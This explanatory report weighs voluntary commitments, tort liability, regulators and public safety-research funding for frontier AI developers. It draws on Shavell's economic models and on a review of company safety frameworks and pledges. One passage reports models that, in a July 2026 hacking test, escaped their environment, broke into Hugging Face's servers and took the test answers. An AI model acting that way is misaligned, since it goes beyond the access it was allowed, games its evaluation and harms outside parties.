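# Self-Regulation or Statutory Regulation for Advanced AI: Voluntary Commitments, Liability, Regulators and Public Funding of Safety Research

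## Why the oversight of AI developers is in dispute, and what the options are

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Several laws define the group by the computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Few companies can afford to join it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They also noted that a handful of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education,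 so a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it.

The dispute is over who should decide what precautions AI developers take. Governments can let developers regulate themselves, make them pay for the harm they cause, impose legal duties on them, or fund safety research.

### The harms at issue

Some of the harm would come from people who misuse a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The risk from weapons is more uncertain. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still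 holds such people back.

A system can also do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in software inside the test environment and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test answers from its database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible. Part of the debate now concerns a real case rather than hypothetical ones, though the incident fell well short of what specialists call loss of control, in which AI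 systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

Everyday harm to users attracts less alarm and is far more common. Models invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Tens of millions of people use "companion" apps, and a small share show signs of growing loneliness. AI products also harm people who do not use them, such as those whose faces appear in sexual images that someone else generated.

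### Why a company's own interest may fall short of the public's

Developers have their own reasons to be careful. Customers abandon a product they cannot trust, and a serious accident brings lawsuits and bad publicity. The case for outside oversight depends on the claim that these reasons are weaker than the public's reasons for wanting developers to be careful.

Much of the harm falls on outsiders. Economists call this an externality, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as a cost that falls on parties outside a transaction. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but its staff had to contain the result. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. If the developer would bear only $5 million of that harm, taking the precaution would gain society $40 million but lose the company $5 million. The developer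 therefore has a financial incentive not to take the precaution, unless something makes it bear more of the harm or requires it to act.

Competition also rewards haste. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that one firm's carelessness can weaken the others' reasons to be careful. Concern for reputation does not fully correct this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a major accident would damage the whole industry's standing, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Each company therefore bears the burden of its own caution while its competitors share the benefit. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said in September 2026 that the pace of development should slow. The Business Times' *Anthropic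 CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* listed as obstacles the fierce rivalry among the three, Chinese competitors, investors eager for profits, and doubt over whether competition law would let the companies coordinate. Governments face a similar problem, since a country that slows its own developers may fear that others will not slow theirs.

Outsiders also cannot see the risks well. A developer knows what data it trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and it may be running more capable models than any it has released. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including security and protecting trade secrets, but buyers cannot reward safety they cannot observe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares this with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers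 who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for the good one. Officials have similar difficulty judging whether a precaution is adequate.

These arguments are stronger for some harms than for others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds much more evidence that developers take too little care over catastrophes than that they neglect frequent, minor accidents with their products. This is roughly what one would expect, since the victim of a minor product failure is often a customer, who can complain or leave.

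A gap between private and public interests does not settle what a government should do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities change from month to month, while evidence about risks arrives slowly and major legislation takes years. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Regulation also faces a commercial and strategic objection. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry, which he regards as critical to global competition and to the American stock market.

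### The four instruments

Lawyers and economists sort the options by when they take effect. Ex ante instruments, such as safety rules and licences, apply before harm happens, while ex post instruments, such as damages and fines, apply afterwards. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule even if nobody has been harmed, whereas a court awards damages only if somebody has. Both kinds aim to change how developers behave before any harm occurs, since the prospect of damages or fines gives a company a reason to take care.

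Self-regulation means rules that companies set and enforce for themselves, individually or as an industry, without legal penalty for breaking them. Developers typically set out these rules in a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. For example, a company might promise to withhold a model that could help a novice produce a pathogen until it has built adequate safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The people who write these rules know the models better than outsiders do, and they can strengthen or weaken a framework without waiting for a legislature.

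Liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused. The injured person sues in a civil court under tort law, the body of law on wrongful injury, and the court orders compensation if the claim succeeds. A negligence standard requires the developer to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires it to pay however careful it was. Product liability, which holds makers responsible for harm from defective products, combines elements of both. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that the ordinary duty of care in American law is broad. A company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never signed a contract with it. In one of their examples, from two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, a model writes a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes and damages machines around the world, and the developer may be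 liable for failing to contain it. Legislatures can expand or limit developers' liability.

Under statutory regulation, legislation sets duties that a public body or the courts enforce. Some duties are light, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents. Others require a developer to meet a technical standard or let an independent auditor examine its work. Licensing goes further by prohibiting a company from starting an activity, such as training or releasing a model above some threshold, until a public authority gives permission. The authority can usually withdraw the licence too, which lets it penalise a company without having to prove what harm the company caused.

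Public funding of safety research addresses a shortage of knowledge. Researchers cannot yet reliably train models to behave as intended or explain why a model produced a given output, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use. Better methods would help every developer and everyone whom a model might harm, whether or not they had paid for the work. If published, these methods are a public good, so each potential funder has too little reason to pay for them. A government can fund universities, independent institutes or its own laboratories, and can give outside researchers the computing power they often lack. Such funding is an ex ante instrument, but it places no duty on any company.

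Real regimes mix these instruments, and one often depends on another. Voluntary practices and regulations can both affect who pays damages, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will usually consider the industry's own safety standards and any statute the developer broke. A legislature can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, and a regulator may need tests that publicly funded researchers have yet to invent. Someone who favours a regulator may also want strong liability, either alongside the regulator or only until it exists.

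### From a licensing proposal to a voluntary accord

All four ideas came up at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told senators that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that he also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release. He thought computing power was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source projects could then continue under a different framework. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was looser and referred to licensing or registration.

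Others at the hearing emphasized different measures. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a safety review before wide release, an agency able to recall products, and funding for safety research. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI. She said her company supported liability based on reasonable care. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, argued that companies should be liable for harm they cause, and added that the industry could take voluntary action without waiting for Congress.

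Congress has not created the agency. Meanwhile, some in the industry changed their views as the models changed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that slowing development had made little sense to him in 2023, when models could not yet operate coherently as autonomous agents, but that the situation was now "totally different". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* links the wider shift among AI executives to incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. The federal response remained voluntary. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) notes that in August the government began a security review of advanced models before release, which companies could choose to join. On 29 September executives of leading AI companies joined Trump in signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which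 leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

In December 2026, federal oversight of frontier AI developers in the United States rests largely on pledges. Three states have passed their own laws, and the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties. Federal policy may change after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress is due in January 2027. Several bills are in circulation, but AP found no clear consensus on their core ideas, and lawmakers have not agreed on preemption, the displacement of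 state law by federal law. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

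## The economic theory of choosing between liability and regulation

Most later economic work on choosing between liability and regulation starts from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984. Shavell identified four things that determine which instrument suits a hazard: whether private parties or the government know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each instrument costs to run. He thought societies had broadly chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

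### How a firm chooses its level of care

The companion paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) contains the mathematics. A firm spends x on care. More spending lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. The expected cost to society is therefore x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Beyond that level, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

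Under strict liability the firm bears all of the harm, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h. A firm that minimises its costs therefore chooses the level of care that is best for society. Negligence can lead to the same result if the court sets the standard of reasonable care correctly, because meeting that standard exactly is then the firm's cheapest option. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that courts applying negligence must work out the right level of care and observe what the firm did, whereas under strict liability they need only measure the harm.

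Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new AI model could cause an accident costing $10 billion. The probability is 1% without a certain precaution and 0.2% with it, and the precaution costs $60 million. It is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $80 million, from $100 million to $20 million. A firm that could pay the full damages, and is sure that its victims would sue, will take it under either strict liability or negligence. Doing so lowers the firm's expected cost from $100 million to $80 million under strict liability, and to $60 million under negligence, because a firm that takes the precaution then owes no damages.

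The two rules differ more in their effect on whether the firm releases the model at all. Suppose the release is worth $70 million before these costs. Even a careful release then loses society $10 million, since the precaution and the remaining risk together cost $80 million. Under strict liability the firm bears the full $80 million and holds the model back. Under negligence it spends $60 million on the precaution, owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, and releases the model for a gain of $10 million. Shavell notes that this weakness of negligence matters more when the expected harm remaining after proper care is greater. It also affects choices that courts find hard to judge, such as how much research and development a firm does.

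### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth. If its assets y are smaller than the harm h, it minimises x + p(x)y, the cost of care plus its expected liability, instead of x + p(x)h, and so takes too little care. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety.

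In the AI example, the firm compares what it expects to pay with and without the precaution:

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without the precaution | 1% of y | 1% of y |
| Expected cost with the precaution | $60 million + 0.2% of y | $60 million |
| The firm takes the precaution if | 0.8% of y exceeds $60 million | 1% of y exceeds $60 million |
| Assets needed | more than $7.5 billion | more than $6 billion |

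A firm with $7 billion would skip the precaution under strict liability, because taking it would raise its expected cost from $70 million to $74 million. Under negligence it would take the precaution, which would lower its expected cost from $70 million to $60 million. Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive because taking care frees it from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. In this example, a firm with less than $6 billion would skip the precaution under either rule. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, dispute that negligence generally produces more care, and find that in more realistic versions of the model it can produce less than strict liability.

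Such firms also have little reason to buy liability insurance. Suppose a firm with $5 billion skips the precaution and buys full cover for the $10 billion accident. A fair premium would be $100 million, half of which would pay for losses the firm would never have borne. If the law made the firm buy full cover anyway, the effect on safety would depend on whether the insurer could verify the precaution. If it could, it would cut the premium from $100 million to $20 million, and the firm would spend $60 million on the precaution to save $80 million. Otherwise, the premium would be the same either way and the firm would have no reason to take care. Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to check equipment than conduct. By the same reasoning, an insurer could more easily confirm that an AI developer had installed access controls than that its staff had tested a model thoroughly.

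Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, depends on the size of the harm as well as the company's resources. The largest developers could pay substantial damages, but not enough to cover harm on the scale of a severe pandemic.

### Harm for which nobody sues

A firm's wealth makes no difference if victims never sue. Shavell writes the chance of a suit as q, so the firm minimises x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller). Suppose q falls from 100% to 50% in the AI example. Even a firm with unlimited assets would then skip the $60 million precaution, because it would save only $40 million under strict liability and $50 million under negligence. A firm able to pay in full would take the precaution only if it expected a suit with a probability above 75% under strict liability or 60% under negligence.

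Courts could correct for victims who don't sue by awarding damages greater than the harm. If half of all victims sue, damages of twice the harm restore the right incentive. In general, the multiplier is 1/q, where q is the share of victims who sue. But doubling the damages to $20 billion makes it harder for a firm to pay them. The precaution would then be worth taking only for firms with more than $15 billion in assets under strict liability, or $12 billion under negligence.

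Shavell notes that victims may not sue when the source of a harm is hard to trace, when the harm appears only years later, or when it is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. All three can apply to AI. Even Hugging Face, a technical company, could not at first trace the July 2026 intrusion to a particular model. A patient whose hospital loses its records to malicious software may never learn that a model helped write it. By contrast, a customer who acts on a chatbot's bad advice knows which product gave it.

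### What a regulator has to know

A safety rule avoids both problems because a regulator can require the $60 million precaution regardless of the firm's assets or how few victims would sue. However, the regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost.

Suppose the same precaution would cost a second firm $100 million because its systems are built differently. It would still prevent only $80 million of expected harm, so requiring it would waste $20 million. Under strict liability, this firm would correctly decline the precaution, provided it could pay damages. Now suppose a regulator sets one rule for five developers, three with the lower cost and two with the higher, because it cannot tell them apart. Requiring the precaution gains $60 million from the first three and loses $40 million on the other two, for a net gain of $20 million. Liability would gain the full $60 million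 if every firm could pay and every victim sued, but nothing if the firms had few assets. In Shavell's model, firms differ in the harm they could cause rather than in the cost of care, but the result is similar. A uniform standard suits the average firm but is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

Frontier AI developers know their own models best, which favours liability. But governments may know more about how a model could be misused, because some knowledge of weapons and of weaknesses in critical infrastructure is secret, and this favours regulation. Shavell extends his model to a case where the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not, and finds that the argument for regulation grows stronger when the true risk is well above the firms' estimate. Firms can also misjudge risks they are well placed to study. *When Does Regulation by Insurance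 Work?* lists overconfidence among the distortions in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. In the example, a founder who thought every probability was half its true value would expect the precaution to save $40 million, and would skip it.

The last of the four determinants is administrative cost. A regulator has to check firms every year, while courts act only after harm has occurred. If supervising a firm cost more than $20 million, the cost would outweigh the net gain from the $60 million precaution. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, litigants' time and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Frontier AI has so few developers that the total cost of supervision should be small compared with a $10 billion accident, although qualified supervisors are scarce and the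 developers want to hire them too.

Together, the four determinants favour liability for most everyday harm to customers, where the company can pay for the damage and the victim knows whom to blame. They favour some regulation of catastrophic risks, where neither condition is likely to hold. But a regulator has to know which precautions to require. Shavell mentions the pasteurisation of milk as a case where a regulator can easily learn the right procedure, but nobody has an equally settled procedure for making a frontier model safe.

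### Why the two instruments can work together

Governments can usually combine liability and regulation. In Shavell's model, every firm must meet a minimum standard and remains liable for any harm it causes. The standard makes firms that liability would barely affect take more care, while the more dangerous firms do more than the standard requires because they fear damages. A regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, which burdens the safer firms less.

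In his numerical example, firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation were the only instrument, the best standard would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| Firms' assets | Chance of suit | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

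With the strongest liability, the $70 standard affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With the weakest, every firm spends what the standard requires, and liability has no additional effect.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen give a different reason for using both liability and regulation in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a 1987 working paper that became an article in the American Economic Review in 1990. In their model, firms can pay damages and victims do sue, but firms do not know what standard of care a court will apply. A little uncertainty makes firms spend too much on care, because a small safety margin greatly improves their chances in court. With a great deal of uncertainty, extra care hardly changes the likely verdict, so firms spend too little. Suppose a firm in the AI example thinks it has a 60% chance of being found negligent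 if it skips the precaution and a 50% chance if it takes it. Skipping the precaution would have an expected cost of $60 million and taking it $70 million, so the firm skips it.

A minimum standard helps because firms then know that no court will accept less care. Kolstad and his co-authors conclude that the best minimum is generally below the ideal level of care, since firms still fear liability and so do more than the minimum requires. Where firms already spend too much on care, a minimum makes matters worse. Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, which was then too new for courts to know what care was reasonable. Frontier AI is in much the same position.

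Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found both explanations unsatisfactory. In Shavell's setting, if courts raised damages to make up for missing lawsuits and all firms were equally wealthy, combining liability and regulation would never beat using the better one alone. In the model with uncertain courts, regulation could achieve the ideal outcome by itself, so liability would be unnecessary. Schmitz offered a simpler reason to use both, which is that firms differ in wealth. Regulation controls firms too poor to be deterred by damages, while liability gives richer firms a reason to do more when they pose a greater danger. This fits frontier AI reasonably well, since some developers belong to the world's richest companies and others are start-ups. Schmitz also noted that a regulator able to set a separate standard for each level of wealth would not need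 to apply both instruments to the same firm, though such a rule might violate equal treatment before the law.

All these arguments for a modest standard assume that companies that meet it can still be held liable. If compliance protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have no reason to do more than the rule required, and the regulator would have to get the whole standard right.

### The Collingridge dilemma

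Shavell's regulator lacks information about individual firms, but with a new technology, nobody may have the information yet. Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, called this problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, society could still change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become visible only as people deploy the technology widely and build economic and social arrangements around it.

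*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls frontier AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma. Rules written now may require tests that turn out to measure the wrong thing, but if governments wait until hospitals and banks have rebuilt their work around a few models, the rules may require changes that those institutions cannot easily make. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", though Collingridge puts more weight on how the technology becomes entrenched while governments wait.

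Under negligence liability, a court judges the developer's precautions after an accident, when more is known, but the developer has to choose them beforehand. The less anyone understands the technology, the harder it is to predict what a court will consider reasonable. In the model of Kolstad and his co-authors, this uncertainty leads to too little care. Strict liability avoids the question of what was reasonable, but the developer still has to estimate the risk.

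Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct later without too much expense or disruption, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For AI, this approach would favour early rules that produce information, such as a duty to report accidents, and standards that an agency can revise without new legislation. It would also count against letting essential services depend on a single model.

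### What the model leaves out

Shavell's firms make their decisions separately, whereas AI developers race one another for customers. Suppose two rivals in the AI example face strict liability and can both pay in full. If only one takes the precaution, it launches later and loses $50 million of profit to the other. Each firm's expected cost is $80 million if both take the precaution and $100 million if neither does. If only one does, its expected cost is $130 million and its rival's is $50 million. Each firm is better off skipping the precaution whatever its rival does, so both skip it despite full liability, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had been careful. A rule that binds both firms prevents this, though it would not reach a competitor in another country.

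Shavell also assumed that the regulator tries to minimise society's costs. But he acknowledged that interest groups influence what governments actually choose, and a regulator under pressure from industry might set the standard too low even if it knew the right one.

Another assumption is that money can measure and repair the harm. If a court valued the $10 billion accident at only $7 billion, because it undervalued deaths or could not value some losses, the precaution would save the firm only $56 million under strict liability. Even a rich firm would then skip it. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial, as after a death or serious injury, and potential victims can change their own exposure to the risk. A combination of liability and regulation may then be best.

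Irreversible harm is a harder case. The formula x + p(x)h treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. That is reasonable for losses a society can recover from, but much less so for a loss that would end the society or remove its ability to correct its mistakes, because the formula omits the value of waiting for better information. Damages would not deter such a loss either, since the developer would not expect courts to survive to award them. A regulator could still act in advance, but it would have no record of similar accidents from which to estimate p(x) and no agreed figure for h.

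## Voluntary commitments by AI companies, and whether they are kept

Self-regulation in frontier AI rests mostly on written promises. Since 2023, developers have made them to two American presidents, at an international summit, and to the public in their own safety frameworks. In a fully worked-out pledge, the company states publicly what it will do, tests its models for dangerous capabilities, compares the results with a threshold it chose in advance, takes a specified precaution if a model crosses the threshold, and publishes enough for outsiders to check.

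Anthropic (2026) calls such promises "if-then" commitments in a review of the framework it first published in September 2023. For example, if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the company would have to tighten its safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic hoped that its staff would treat those safeguards as required for launching a model, that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments to act.

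A company that breaks a voluntary pledge pays no fine. Apart from its leaders' convictions, its only reason to keep the pledge is the fear of losing the trust of customers, staff, investors and officials. In the earlier example of two rivals racing for customers, skipping the precaution saved each firm $30 million, whatever the other did. If both had pledged to take the precaution, a firm would have a financial reason to keep its pledge only if the expected cost of lost trust exceeded $30 million. If outsiders had a one-in-four chance of finding out, the loss on discovery would have to exceed $120 million. A pledge that outsiders cannot check is therefore weak even when the company values its reputation.

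Anthropic's policy illustrates two advantages of self-regulation, speed and expertise. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026, and no legislature could revise a technical rule that often. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons that appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model now crosses this threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and follow the same practice in countries with different laws.

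Some voluntary practices later become binding. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks like the one Anthropic introduced. Pledges may also matter in court. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that they can shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign them. But while a commitment remains voluntary, a company can weaken it as quickly as it can improve it.

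### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outsiders, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to research AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

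According to Wang and colleagues, the July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the September commitments only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies did not name any capability at which they would hold a model back, and the White House did not set up a system for monitoring the commitments. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

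The next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came closer to the five-part pledge. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed them at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

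Many developers published frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example. Others missed the deadline by a wide margin. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

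### What companies could show for their 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues examined whether the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the original text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats or reported its models' limitations. The researchers searched what the companies had published up to the end of 2024, using a language model to help find documents. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

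The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety, had the six highest scores, and early signatories tended to do better than late ones. Companies did worst on securing model weights, which was scored on three indicators. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

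A zero means that the researchers found no document good enough to show that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, and some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore poor evidence about how secure the weights were. The scores could also be too generous, because companies earned points for describing practices that nobody had inspected. They also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, since a company might have taken the same steps anyway.

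The study does show that the public could not verify much of what the companies had promised. About a year and a half after the first companies signed, their documents supported only about half of the group's promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, fit each signatory's role in the industry, and require disclosure. For example, a company could report after six months what it had done to meet each commitment.

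### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a broader approach. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored above C+.

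| Developer | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed the September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

These grades are expert opinions, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A low grade can therefore reflect disagreement with the institute as well as poor practice, and does not by itself mean that a company broke a promise.

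The index's details show where the frameworks fail as pledges. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Under frameworks like these, a developer could run every test and still decide afterwards what to do about the results.

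The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement ready. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their bans on military use of their models.

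### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change is the easiest of the four to examine because the company explained its reasons at length. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready, and many readers took the promise as binding.

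A footnote in the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate.

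The policy did influence what the company built. To meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It put these safeguards into effect in May 2025. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied them as a precaution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and some companies introduced similar classifiers.

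The thresholds proved harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Once its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. These difficulties weakened the hope that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act.

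To explain the problem with safeguards for more capable models, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers from stealing model weights is "currently not possible". The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could force it to pay for very expensive safeguards or to pause. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the company's reasons for changing the policy.

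Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what its rivals do. Stronger measures, including security against theft by most states, are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

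Anthropic's promise to delay still applies in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which the February version defined as one that can compress two years of AI progress into a single year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The promise does not cover a close race in which some rivals are careless, the situation that most worries critics of self-regulation.

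Anthropic offers more disclosure in place of the broader promise. It publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports cover some models that only its staff use. A report needs review by an outside expert only if it concerns a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it.

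Anthropic's main reason for the change is that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

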